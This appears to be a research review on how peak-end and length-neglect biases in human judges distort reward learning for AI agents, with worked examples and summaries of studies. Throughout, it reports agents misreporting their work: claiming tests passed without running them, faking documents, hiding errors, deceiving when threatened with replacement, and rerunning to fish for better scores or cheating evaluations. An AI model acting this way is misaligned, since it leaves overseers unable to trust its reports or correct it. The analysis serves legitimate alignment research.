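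Reb and Cropanzano (2007), in *Evaluating Dynamic Performance*, found a similar preference in ratings of employees. Participants followed several employees' weekly performance over a simulated 26 weeks. Both the average and the trend strongly affected their ratings, and they rated employees higher for improving. These effects depended on how the information was displayed. Real workplaces may differ, since in a group of 1,100 state troopers, supervisors gave lower annual ratings to those whose performance had improved over the year.

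Favoring runs that improve can help a judge predict future performance, because an agent that learns from early failures may do better on the next task. But when the judge is rating the run itself, this preference rewards an agent for having started badly. The preference should be stronger when judges are asked how working with the agent felt, as it was when people rated their feelings about other experiences.

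### Other influences on the verdict

A judge who reads only the agent's final report will also appear to overweight the ending, even without a peak-end effect in her memory. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final reports with logs from more than 5,000 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in 11. One agent reported that all tests had passed although it had not run any. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. Someone relying on the report would therefore miss many of the agent's departures from its plan in the middle of the run.

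Experienced users may be harder to mislead. In interviews for *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 12 people who regularly worked with coding agents wanted to see more than the final result and doubted the reliability of agents' own summaries. Most reviewed the work after the agent had finished. To test whether judges respond to the closing message or the last action, researchers could change the message while leaving every action the same, then change the last action while leaving the message the same. If only the message affects the verdict, the judges are probably reading little else.

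People's impression of the whole process can also override the result. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to check an agent's answers, those who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Interfaces that emphasized the overall process made this worse. These people may have been doing something closer to averaging across the run, rather than relying on the outcome or on one dramatic moment.

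Judges could also mistake length for effort, as some AI judges seem to do. Length is a poor sign of quality, at least in research. *Into the Unknown* (2026) analyzed 105 submissions by agents working on open scientific problems. When different agents worked on the same problem, longer runs tended to produce worse submissions. For any given agent, neither time nor the number of steps made a clear difference to quality.

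Visible work may still impress people. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied a French government website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbot answers. The same texts won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually, as if the model were writing them, and 29% when they appeared all at once. Among answers that appeared gradually, taking longer had no detectable benefit. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether visitors were rewarding apparent effort or found the gradual text easier to follow. If apparent effort explains the result, a step-by-step replay could make a long run look more diligent than a collapsed log would.

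The padding test for AI judges would also help separate these influences in people, if researchers added the useless steps to the middle of a good run. Judges who neglect length should split evenly between the original and the padded version, those who take length for effort should prefer the padded one, and those who mind the waste should prefer the original. An even split could also mean that half the judges like long runs and half dislike them, so researchers would need several choices from each judge to tell which.

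## What reward does a learner infer from peak-and-end judgments?

A learning algorithm that assumes judges add up the steps can reward a harmful action. In the shared-folder example, run B repeats run A and adds a tidying step that does further harm of 4, but a judge who averages the peak and the end chooses run B with probability 0.88. The algorithm receives only such choices and must infer each step's value from them.

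### The value of the tidying step

An additive learner gives each kind of step a fixed value and scores a run by the sum. Runs A and B share their first three steps, so the values of those steps cancel:

score of B − score of A = value of the tidying step

The Bradley–Terry formula turns this gap into a probability. Solving it for the gap gives

value of the tidying step = ln(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ +2

The true value is −4. The learner still calculated correctly, because under the additive assumption only the value it inferred explains why the judge chose run B 88% of the time.

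Now suppose the judge also compares run B with a longer version in which the agent repeats the tidying step. The peak harm is still 8 and the final harm is still 4, so the judge splits evenly between the two. Taken alone, this pair implies that tidying is worth 0. But the learner has only one value for tidying and must use it for both pairs. If the two pairs are equally common, the best-fitting value predicts the average of the two probabilities, 0.69:

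value of the tidying step = ln(0.69 / 0.31) ≈ +0.8

This value is closer to the truth but still has the wrong sign. With nine pairs of the second kind for every pair of the first, it falls to about +0.15. Even splits move the value toward zero but never make it negative.

The learner undervalues useful steps in the same way. A peak-end judge has no preference between run C, with six steps worth 3 each, and a run with twelve such steps. The learner therefore assigns no value to the six extra steps, which were worth 18 in total.

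The value inferred for a step also depends on what happened before it. Suppose one agent does harm of 1 and stops, while another does the same and then tidies the folder, which does harm of 4. The judge's harm score rises from 1 to 4, so she chooses the longer run only 5% of the time, and the learner infers a value of −3 for tidying. If the data contain this pair and the original one equally often, the inferred value is about −0.14. The value inferred for tidying can therefore be positive or negative, depending on how often it followed something worse.

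### Why more comparisons don't help

The learner's estimate will typically be within about 0.3 of +2 after 100 comparisons of runs A and B, and within about 0.03 after 10,000. Because +2 is the wrong answer, more data of the same kind makes the learner more certain of a wrong answer. This error is called bias, and it doesn't average out as noise does.

Noise has a much milder effect in this example. A judge who adds up the steps correctly would choose run B only 2% of the time. If she picks at random in one comparison out of five, she chooses run B about 11% of the time, and the learner infers a value of about −2. Her random choices halve the penalty but don't change its sign. A learner given her rate of guessing could recover the true value of −4.

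Adding judges helps only if they use different rules. If some judges follow the peak-end rule and all the others add up the steps, the inferred value becomes positive once about 56% follow the peak-end rule. Judges who average the steps don't correct the error, because they choose run B 56% of the time, which implies a value of +0.25. The size of the error depends heavily on whether judges average the steps or follow the peak-end rule, but in this pair of runs both rules reward the harmful step.

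### Why no set of step values fits

No fixed step values reproduce the choices of a judge who scores a run by its best step. She is indifferent between a run with one step she rates 6 and a run with two such steps, so the learner must give that step a value of 0. By the same reasoning, a step she rates 3 must also get a value of 0. The learner therefore predicts an even split between a run whose only step she rates 6 and a run whose only step she rates 3, although she clearly prefers the first.

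It is even easier to show that a sum over steps can't match the preferences of a judge who goes by the ending. She prefers the run 3, 6 to the run 6, 3, but a sum gives the same total in either order.

The learner can get around this if its description of the situation includes some history. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, show how to turn almost any score for a whole run into a sum. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step changes the score of the run so far:

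reward for a step = score of the run including the step − score of the run before it

These changes always add up to the final score. To calculate them for a peak, the learner must know the highest value so far. To calculate them for an ending, it must know the value of the previous step. Alternatively, it can count the last step's value once, when the run stops, provided that the recorded state shows that the run has ended. Here is the calculation for run B:

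| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done by the step | 2 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 19 |
| Rise in the highest harm so far | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Change from the previous step's harm | 2 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |
| Mean of the two changes | 2 | 3 | 3 | −2 | 6 |

The bottom row adds up to 6, the peak-end judge's score for the run. It also shows that tidying came out at +2 because the fourth step reduces the harm by 2 in the judge's scoring.

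An agent trained on such a score needs the same history to choose well. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives an example in which only the highest reward counts and the agent has already received 6. It can now take a gamble that gives 12 or 0 with equal chances, or a safer option that gives 9 or 7. Because the agent keeps its 6 if the gamble gives 0, the gamble leaves it with an average of 9, against 8 for the safer option. An agent that didn't know about the earlier reward would calculate an average of only 6 for the gamble and wrongly choose the safer option.

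Nägele and colleagues found that this extra information also helps in practice. They trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft while keeping its top speed low. Agents that tracked the highest speed so far balanced the two goals better than agents that received a penalty for speed at every moment.

Direct preference optimization and models that learn how much weight each step had can use the run's history, so they can imitate a peak-end judge much better than models with fixed step values. But a learner that exactly reproduced the bottom row of the table would still treat the harmful tidying as an improvement.

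### Summed reward and regret

Researchers have found that people depart from the additive assumption, though not in tests of the peak-end rule. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) compared two accounts of how people choose between short segments. In the usual account, a segment's score in the Bradley–Terry formula is its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it.

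The sum ignores where a segment starts and where it leads. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall but ends before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

The alternative is *regret*, the shortfall from the best available actions:

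regret of a segment = sum over steps of [V*(state) − Q*(state, action)]

V*(state) is the total reward an ideal agent would collect from that state onward. Q*(state, action) is the total if the agent takes that action and behaves ideally afterward. The best action therefore has a regret of zero, and every other action has a positive regret. Suppose each move has a reward of −1 and the agent makes two moves away from its goal. Each of these moves reduces the achievable total by 2, 1 for the move itself and 1 for the extra distance, so the segment's regret is 4. Two moves toward the goal have a regret of 0, although the rewards in both segments sum to −2.

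Lower regret is better, so the Bradley–Terry formula takes the two regrets in reverse order:

P(segment 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret 2 − regret 1)))

Knox and colleagues tested which account fits people better using a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. In the game, reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road. Some squares also contained coins or roadblocks. Online participants learned these values and practiced driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of path segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

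Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more between its start and end. Regret also predicted people's choices better overall than partial return did. Its average prediction error was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return, on a scale where lower is better and guessing scores 0.69. This is roughly equivalent to giving people's actual choices a probability of 57% under regret and 54% under partial return, compared with 50% for guessing. Regret still leaves most of the variation in these choices unexplained.

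Assuming regret, the better account of the choices, helped most when data were scarce. With training sets of about 18 to 90 choices, learners that assumed regret produced a near-optimal driver more often than those that assumed partial return. With about 180 or more, both always did, though regret usually kept a small advantage. The researchers collected a second batch of pairs only to help the partial-return learners, so the comparison was not biased against them. Without that batch, those learners had produced drivers worse than one that moved at random.

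### When a learner mistakes regret for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what an algorithm learns if it assumes people choose by partial return when they actually choose by regret. The algorithm fits a value to each step so that the sums explain people's choices, and the values that do so are the negatives of the steps' regrets. This quantity, called the optimal advantage, is 0 for the best action in each situation and negative for every other action.

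Using the optimal advantage as a reward does little harm. An ideal agent earns 0 at every step, which is the highest reward possible, so the best behavior stays the same. Training can even become faster, because the agent learns right away whether an action was a mistake, without waiting for the consequences.

The learner's reward estimates can all be off by the same amount without changing its predictions for segments of equal length, so the choices can't show where zero should be. But this error may completely change the agent's behavior. In a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, adding 2 makes each step's reward +1, and the best plan is to avoid the goal forever. If the error makes every step's reward negative, an agent may instead stop when it should continue.

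Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds, with simulated judges who chose by regret. They compared two agents: one took the action with the highest estimated advantage, and the other treated the advantage as a reward to accumulate. The two performed differently in 75 cases. For 73 of these, the researchers correctly predicted which agent would do better, based on whether the second agent could gain reward by going in circles and whether the task should end. Including segments that continue past the end of a task, with no further reward, moved the estimated zero closer to its correct value but did not remove the error.

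Whole runs usually differ in length, so an amount added to every step no longer cancels when their totals are compared. The judges' choices then carry information about where zero is on the reward scale, but only through how the judges treat length. If they neglect it, as in the comparison between six and twelve steps worth 3, the learner sets the value of routine steps to zero only because the judges ignored how many there were.

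A learner that mistakes regret for reward can still produce a good agent, because regret ranks the actions correctly in each situation. But when a learner mistakes a peak-end judgment for a sum, the judge's choices already rank harmful tidying above stopping, and the learner can't correct that ranking by interpreting the values differently.

### Why the two accounts agree on whole runs

If the environment always responds to an action in the same way, the regret formula simplifies. The ideal values of the states in the middle cancel, which leaves

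regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

Two runs of the same task have the same start, so V*(start) is the same for both. If both runs have finished and no reward can follow, V*(end) is zero. The difference in regret then equals the difference in summed reward. For example, if an ideal agent would earn 10 and two agents earn 7 and 4, their regrets are 3 and 6, so the first agent is ahead by 3 on both measures.

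Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested a method with simulated judges on tasks such as traffic control and pandemic policy. They chose to compare whole runs partly because calculating regret for these tasks would have been very difficult, and summing the rewards of whole runs let them simulate judges without relying on the partial-return account of segments. They suspect that the resulting loss of information about single steps caused some of the noise in their results.

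The agreement holds only if the step values include lasting effects, as they do in runs A and B. It can also fail if a step limit cuts off two runs, because one agent may have been a single step from finishing. Someone who could continue from there would have good reason to prefer that agent's run, even if both agents had earned the same so far.

The two accounts also differ when chance affects the outcome. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle that enters a tunnel and comes out at a random exit, one of which leads to a fatal collision with a sheep. Under the regret account, a bad gamble is a mistake even if the vehicle comes out close to its goal, while someone judging by outcome would rate the lucky run well. The download from a server that works 95% of the time poses the same problem for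 agent runs. People probably fall between the two accounts, since Baron and Hershey's students let outcomes influence their ratings even when told to judge the decision.

Under the regret model, the judge imagines ideal behavior after the segment ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people instead imagine what this particular agent would do. A short road along a cliff, for example, is the better choice only if the driver is unlikely to slip. In the paper's experiment, participants watched a self-driving car either drive well or crash, then chose between faster and more cautious driving, all of it legal. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (46 people per group, p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from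 a third group that had seen no video.

Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a judge's wrong belief can harm the trained agent. The proof covers a simple case in which judges compare single steps without error and the learner stores a separate choice for each situation. If the judge's estimate of an action's value is off by δ, the agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor applied at each later step. When γ is 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the error.

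In their formula, the judge's beliefs about the future also cancel out when both runs start from the same point, have finished and involve no chance. The calculation is the same as for regret, except that the imagined agent's prospects replace the ideal agent's. A judge might still mark down a finished run for taking the cliff road because she thinks the next attempt could go wrong, but she no longer has to guess how this one would have ended.

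Runs A and B start from the same point and both finish, so regret and summed reward both predict that people will choose run B about 2% of the time. A judge who follows the peak-end rule chooses it 88% of the time. Judges comparing whole runs must remember or review everything that happened, whereas short segments require little memory but leave judges to imagine what came before and after.

### How much damage can a small error do?

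Every learner relies on a simplified model of people, so it matters whether small inaccuracies in that model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The main results concern inverse reinforcement learning, a related problem in which the learner infers a reward from people's behavior rather than from their preferences between two runs. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, worked out exactly how far people's behavior can differ from the model before the error in the reward exceeds a chosen limit. They conclude that very mild inaccuracies in the model can lead to very large errors.

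Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they also prove a pessimistic theorem for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations, one can construct a hypothetical person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the assumed account but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half the largest possible squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

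The construction is artificial, however. The imagined person behaves almost exactly as assumed, but is much more likely to take the specific actions that appear in the data. Real people are unlikely to have a bias that matches the learner's data set so closely.

Their second theorem rules out such cases with a condition called strong log-concavity. It requires the logarithm of an action's probability to curve downward, by at least a fixed amount c, as the reward's parameters change. Roughly, once an increase in some parameter has made an action less likely, a further increase can't make it more likely again. If raising the value of chocolate makes someone choose vanilla less often, raising it further shouldn't bring vanilla back. Under this condition,

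expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between real and assumed behavior

The divergence is zero when the assumed probabilities match the real ones and grows as the two differ more. A more accurate account of people therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The condition can fail even in simple navigation tasks, but in all of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the inferred reward improved as the assumed account came closer to the real behavior. The experiments included simulated people who were shortsighted or overconfident, and a spacecraft-landing game for which ten real people provided demonstrations.

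Neither theorem covers comparisons between runs, but the additive Bradley–Terry formula has a similar downward curve wherever the two runs contain different steps. Tiny departures from the formula should therefore cause limited error in the inferred reward when the data include many informative pairs, but the departure for runs A and B is not tiny.

A small average error doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose judges add up the steps in 99 pairs out of 100 and follow the peak-end rule only in the hundredth, which compares runs A and B. The assumed account is almost perfect on average. But if the other 99 pairs contain no tidying, they provide no information about its value, and so no curvature to limit the error. The learner still sets the value of tidying at +2.

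## What would an agent trained on such judgments do?

A learner that assigns +2 to a harmful tidying step gives the agent an incentive to tidy, but how the agent responds depends on the training method. No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on judgments known to follow the peak-end rule. Such an agent's behavior can still be calculated for three common kinds of learner, and studies of existing models provide some indirect evidence.

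### When the reward model adds up the steps

Under the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy, with weight β, the best policy multiplies each run's old probability by exp(score/β). Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes RLHF as this kind of "exponential tilting" and shows that it can amplify errors in the learned reward. With β = 1, a tidying step valued at +2 gives

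new odds of tidying = old odds × exp(2) ≈ 7.4 × old odds

Suppose that before training, the agent tidied the folder after 5% of its harmful deletions, and that it can tidy only once. If the learner values tidying at +2 and β = 1, training raises this to 28%. At a value of +0.8, the odds rise about 2.2-fold and the agent tidies roughly 10% of the time. A weaker penalty makes the change much larger. With β = 0.5, a value of +2 raises the odds 55-fold, and the agent tidies 74% of the time.

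An additive reward model also adds reward for every repetition. Suppose the old agent had a probability p of tidying instead of stopping each time it could stop. Training multiplies a run's probability by 7.4 for each tidying step it contains. If p is 10%, the average number of tidying steps rises from 0.11 to 2.8. If p is above 13.5%, each extra tidying step makes a run more likely, so the agent will usually continue until it reaches its step limit.

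Collecting new comparisons during training would partly correct this. Once the agent tidies often, many pairs of runs will differ only in how often it tidied. The judge will prefer each run in these pairs about half the time, which will pull the value assigned to tidying toward zero. Developers who collect judgments once and then train for a long time won't get this correction.

When judges neglect length, the same learner assigns zero value to useful routine steps, so training does not push the agent to take them more or less often. If developers also subtract a small penalty for length or tool calls, as Truong and colleagues did, the agent will get a higher reward by skipping useful checks.

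### When the reward model copies the judge

A reward model that takes the run's history into account can score whole runs just as the judge does. An agent trained on it has no reason to tidy repeatedly, but it has other ways to improve its score. Here are five short runs in which each number is the harm done by one step:

| Harm done by each step | Total harm | Harm as a peak-end judge scores it |
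|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8, 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 8, 4, 4 | 16 | 6 |
| 8, 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 8, 7, 7, 0 | 22 | 4 |

After a serious mistake, the agent scores best by adding one mild closing step, ideally a harmless one. Adding more steps of the same kind doesn't raise its score. The last row is more worrying, because once the agent has done harm of 8, further harm of up to 8 doesn't lower its score as long as the run ends with a mild step. Real judges may be less forgiving, since the people who earned their payments in Langer and colleagues' experiment did mind repeated peak losses.

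When steps benefit the user, the agent should aim for one striking success and stop there. Run D, with steps worth 0, 0, 0, 6, 1 and 5, scores 5.5. If the agent stopped after the step worth 6, the run would score 6, but the user would lose the last two steps, worth another 6 in total. The agent also gains from risky attempts at something impressive, because a failed attempt in the middle of a run doesn't lower the run's highest point.

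This agent isn't rewarded for length itself, but its runs may still get longer or shorter. If each step has a 10% chance of producing something striking, a 12-step run has a 72% chance of containing at least one such step, and a 45-step run has a 99% chance. An agent seeking a high point would therefore tend to work longer. If serious mistakes are the greater concern, it would tend to stop sooner, because each additional step is another chance to make one.

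### When every step of the winner gets credit

Runs A and B differ only in the tidying step, so direct preference optimization treats them much as the additive learner does. But most pairs of runs have little in common, so a single comparison can also reinforce a harmful step that the reviewer overlooked or forgave, such as agent B's deletion of the configuration file.

*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) analyzes related methods that give every step of a run the same credit, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. It proves that if the choice of action at some point doesn't affect the final score, the updates to that choice average out to zero over many comparisons, though individual updates still add noise.

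A harmful middle step often has no effect on a peak-end judge's score. If the result carries over, training on many fresh runs would, on average, neither encourage nor discourage such steps, so the agent would keep whatever bad habits it already had in the middle of its runs. A judge who added up the harm would discourage those steps.

Pernot and Retault also show that the clarity of the training signal, relative to ideal credit for each step, falls roughly with the square root of the share of steps that affect the score. If only 3 steps in 45 do, this relative clarity is about a quarter of what it would be if every step did. A peak-end judge reduces that share further by ignoring most of the middle of the run. Direct preference optimization often reuses a fixed set of pairs, so accidental links between harmful steps and winning runs may not average out.

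Some links would be systematic. An agent that skips a slow check may have more steps left to polish its summary, and one that breaks something may look impressive when it fixes the damage. If such runs win more often, training will favor skipping checks or causing damage, no matter how many comparisons developers collect.

### Judges who miss part of a run

A theorem covers the more general problem of an agent whose judges don't see everything it does. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, distinguish the true value of a run from its apparent value. The apparent value is what the judge expects the run to be worth, given what she saw and what she believes about the rest. From these they define two errors:

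overestimation = apparent value − true value, or 0 if this is negative

underestimation = true value − apparent value, or 0 if this is negative

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another if the judge overestimates its work by more on average and its average apparent value is higher. It shows *overjustification* if the judge underestimates its work by less on average but its average true value is lower. Neither definition requires the agent to intend to deceive.

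The theorem compares a policy that is best by apparent value but not by true value with one that is best by true value but not by apparent value. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The first policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. The reason is a short piece of arithmetic:

average apparent value = average true value + average overestimation − average underestimation

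The first policy looks better than the second but is worth less. Overestimation must therefore have risen, or underestimation must have fallen.

Lang and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log. If the judge sees no message, she can't tell whether the installation failed or the agent never attempted it. The agent learns to hide its failures unless she is suspicious enough. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a suspicious judge may think the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to produce a long log that the judge would rather not read. Lang and colleagues extend their analysis to direct preference optimization, so removing the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

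Lang and colleagues don't apply the theorem to memory. A peak-end judge may have watched the whole run and simply given most of it no weight. But the arithmetic works for any difference between apparent and true value, so it seems reasonable to treat the ignored moments as moments she didn't see. The two pairs of runs from the earlier example then illustrate both failures:

| Choice | Change in true value | Change in apparent value | Change in error |
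|---|---|---|---|
| B instead of A | −4 | +2 | Overestimation rises by 6 |
| D instead of C | −6 | +2.5 | Underestimation falls by 8.5 |

An agent that moves from run A to run B shows deceptive inflation, because further harm makes its work look better. An agent that moves from run C to run D shows overjustification, because it gives up steady benefits for a few that the judge will count. These labels depend on where zero is on the judge's scale, which comparisons can't reveal. Moving the zero can turn one failure into the other, but at least one always remains. The proof doesn't cover a judge who remembers different moments each time she sees the same run.

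### A peak bias in the learning algorithm

Some learning algorithms overvalue peaks even when the rewards they receive are correct. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to estimate the value of two ten-step paths. The steady path gave a reward of 2 at every step. The other gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the other steps. With rewards discounted by 5% per step, the steady path was worth 16.05 and the peaked one 12.81.

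The network learned with an eligibility trace, a record that passes credit for a reward back to earlier steps. A setting between 0 and 1, called λ, controls how far back the credit reaches. When λ was between about 0.15 and 0.50, the network wrongly valued the peaked path above the steady one.

Veselý and colleagues attribute this to the size of the updates. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent changes the network's weights in proportion to the error, so a large, unexpected reward causes a large change. Because all the estimates share the same weights, one such change can outweigh many small ones. The bias disappeared when they used RMSprop, an optimizer that divides each update by the typical size of recent ones.

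This condition makes the bias less of a concern for current agents, since developers usually train language models with optimizers that make a similar adjustment. The experiment's network also had only 16 hidden units, and it estimated values rather than choosing actions. Veselý and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism could explain the peak-end rule in people, but their experiment provides little evidence about endings. Their formula multiplies the weight by λ at each later step, so at λ = 0.3 the last step counts about one fifty-thousandth as much as the first. Where the bias occurs, it would add to any peak bias in the judgments.

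### Do trained models learn to impress their judges?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it used single answers, not agent runs. It trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. Training raised the rate at which people approved the models' work by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved its accuracy. The table shows how often people accepted wrong work.

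| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from general chatbot votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming result comes closest to the predictions about agents. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest. Training made the model's programs harder to read and better at passing the human judges' tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them.

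The evidence from the questions is much weaker. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post, examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the passage. The model being trained saw so little of it that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The post then corrected these problems for the reward model based on chatbot votes and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness.

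The critics tested only that one version and didn't repeat the study with human judges. They also found that about a third of the programming prompts had been cut short, which may have inflated that result too. The original experiment still shows what can happen when a reward model can't check whether an answer is true, as in Lang and colleagues' theorem, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in ordinary training.

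More recent studies look at agents' final reports. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) define deception as a report that indicates success when the run failed. They gave 11 models tasks that the models couldn't complete as instructed. When the file-reading tool was broken, the models answered without mentioning the problem 62.5% of the time on average. When they had to download a document that didn't exist, they created a fake one and passed it off as real 45% of the time. GPT-5 never created a fake document without disclosing it.

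The problem persists in newer models and seems to be worse in long tasks. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on pairs of tasks that differed only in whether something encouraged deception, such as a warning that the agent might be replaced if it missed a deadline. In long workflows, the average rate of deception rose from 31% without such encouragement to 87% with it, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 1.5% to 48%. Another AI model judged whether a run was deceptive, and it agreed with people on 97% of a sample of 100.

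Agents may also present chance results as achievements. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a method for training AI models. When progress stalled, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which let random variation produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns. R&D World reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 acknowledges cases of cheating and fabricated research results.

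One would expect an agent rewarded for its peak to report the best of many attempts, but none of these studies traces the behavior to peak-end judgments. Owen and Bye say it is unclear whether the models were cheating intentionally, confused or acting incoherently. Guo and colleagues suggest that training rewards answers that look complete and doesn't penalize ignored tool errors enough, but they didn't vary the training to test this.

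The behavior is partly due to the prompt. In three models, dropping the required answer format reduced unreported failures from 88–95% to 48–73%. Telling the models to report problems and not to guess also helped, though they still gave deceptive answers in 25–50% of cases.

Several kinds of training could produce the same inflated report. Judges may have given too much weight to the ending, or they may have read only the report. The agent may have learned to game an automatic score, or to imitate confident reports written by people. The peak-end rule implies, more specifically, that agents will improve their endings at the expense of the middle even when judges have seen the whole run, but none of these studies measured that.

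### What limits the effect

The penalty for leaving the reference policy keeps rare behavior rare, at least at first. If the odds of a harmful closing step are 1 to 10,000, a 7.4-fold increase still leaves the step in fewer than one run in a thousand. But developers often train in several rounds, each using the latest policy as the new reference. If the step keeps its value of +2, three rounds multiply the odds by about 400, and the agent takes the step in roughly 4% of runs.

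Automatic tests of the outcome offer stronger protection. If developers discard every run that fails a test, a pleasant ending can't make up for a broken program. The judge's bias then affects only the choice among successful runs, which can differ in how much unnecessary work the agent does or how it describes that work. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actually being correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

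A test helps only if it measures the outcome itself. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly revise work whose success depended on how simulated users responded. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of those rounds brought none. An AI judge read the full work, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, but 44% of the rounds it accepted made the results worse. It also rejected 38% of the real improvements.

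On another task, where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, the same judge did not accept false progress. This was a small pilot with no training. It suggests that careful reading can be enough for some tasks, while others require a measurement the agent can't influence or a judgment made after the consequences are known.

Tests also cover only part of what matters. In the shared-folder example, a test might check that the files have the right names but not that the customer records are still there. Tests are easiest to write for programming, but even there deception rates varied between models. Across the nine models, encouragement produced deception in an average of 37% of Xu and colleagues' coding tasks, compared with 51% of tasks that required reporting on the use of tools. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 instead deceived more often in coding (68% and 64%) than in tool use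 (about 36% each).

Agents can game the tests as well. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimated the length of the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR doesn't regard either figure as reliable, but the difference shows how much an automatic score can depend on whether cheating is detected. An agent trained on a score that counts undetected cheating as success would learn to cheat more, even if no human judge compared its runs.

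## Which ways of asking reduce the distortion?

Automatic tests can't settle every comparison, so developers also have reason to improve people's judgments. They can change what judges see, how much of a run they judge at a time, what question they answer and when they answer it. Researchers have tried most of these changes, but often on lists of discomfort ratings, unpleasant sounds or short robot videos instead of agent runs. Some changes correct one error but leave another, and a few could make judgments worse.

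### Drawing both runs on the same scale

Hardly anyone who read lists of discomfort ratings added up the numbers. Liersch and McKenzie suspected that the lists were partly responsible, because averaging a column of numbers feels easier than adding it. So they showed another 38 students the same episodes as bar charts. Each bar showed the discomfort during five minutes, and every chart had room for ten bars, so a 15-minute episode filled three spaces and left seven empty.

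The students scored each episode from 0 (not bad at all) to 100 (extremely bad). Students who read lists scored the 35-minute episodes only about 3 points higher than the 15-minute ones. For students who saw charts, the reported averages imply a difference of about 12 points, and each increase in length raised the scores significantly. Liersch and McKenzie's conclusion that the charts eliminated duration neglect is slightly too strong, because the longer episodes contained more than twice as much discomfort in total, but the scores from students who saw charts rose by only about 30%.

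The students seem to have judged how much of the chart the bars covered. When every chart has room for ten bars, a larger covered area means a larger total. Liersch and McKenzie tested this explanation on 120 new students by cutting some charts off where the episode ended, so that the share covered depended on the bars' average height and not their number. The effect of length shrank from about 11 points to about 5. Making the charts of longer episodes visibly wider made no difference, so people can see that an episode is longer without giving its length much weight. Printing a step count above each run may therefore do little to make people weigh its length.

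A third experiment, with 94 students, suggests that people use whichever method is easiest. The students found averaging easier than adding for both lists and charts, but they found estimating the covered area of a chart about as easy as averaging. After the first experiment, 89% of the students who had seen charts said they had judged by eye. The improvement didn't depend on careful calculation, so it may carry over to annotators who spend a minute on each comparison.

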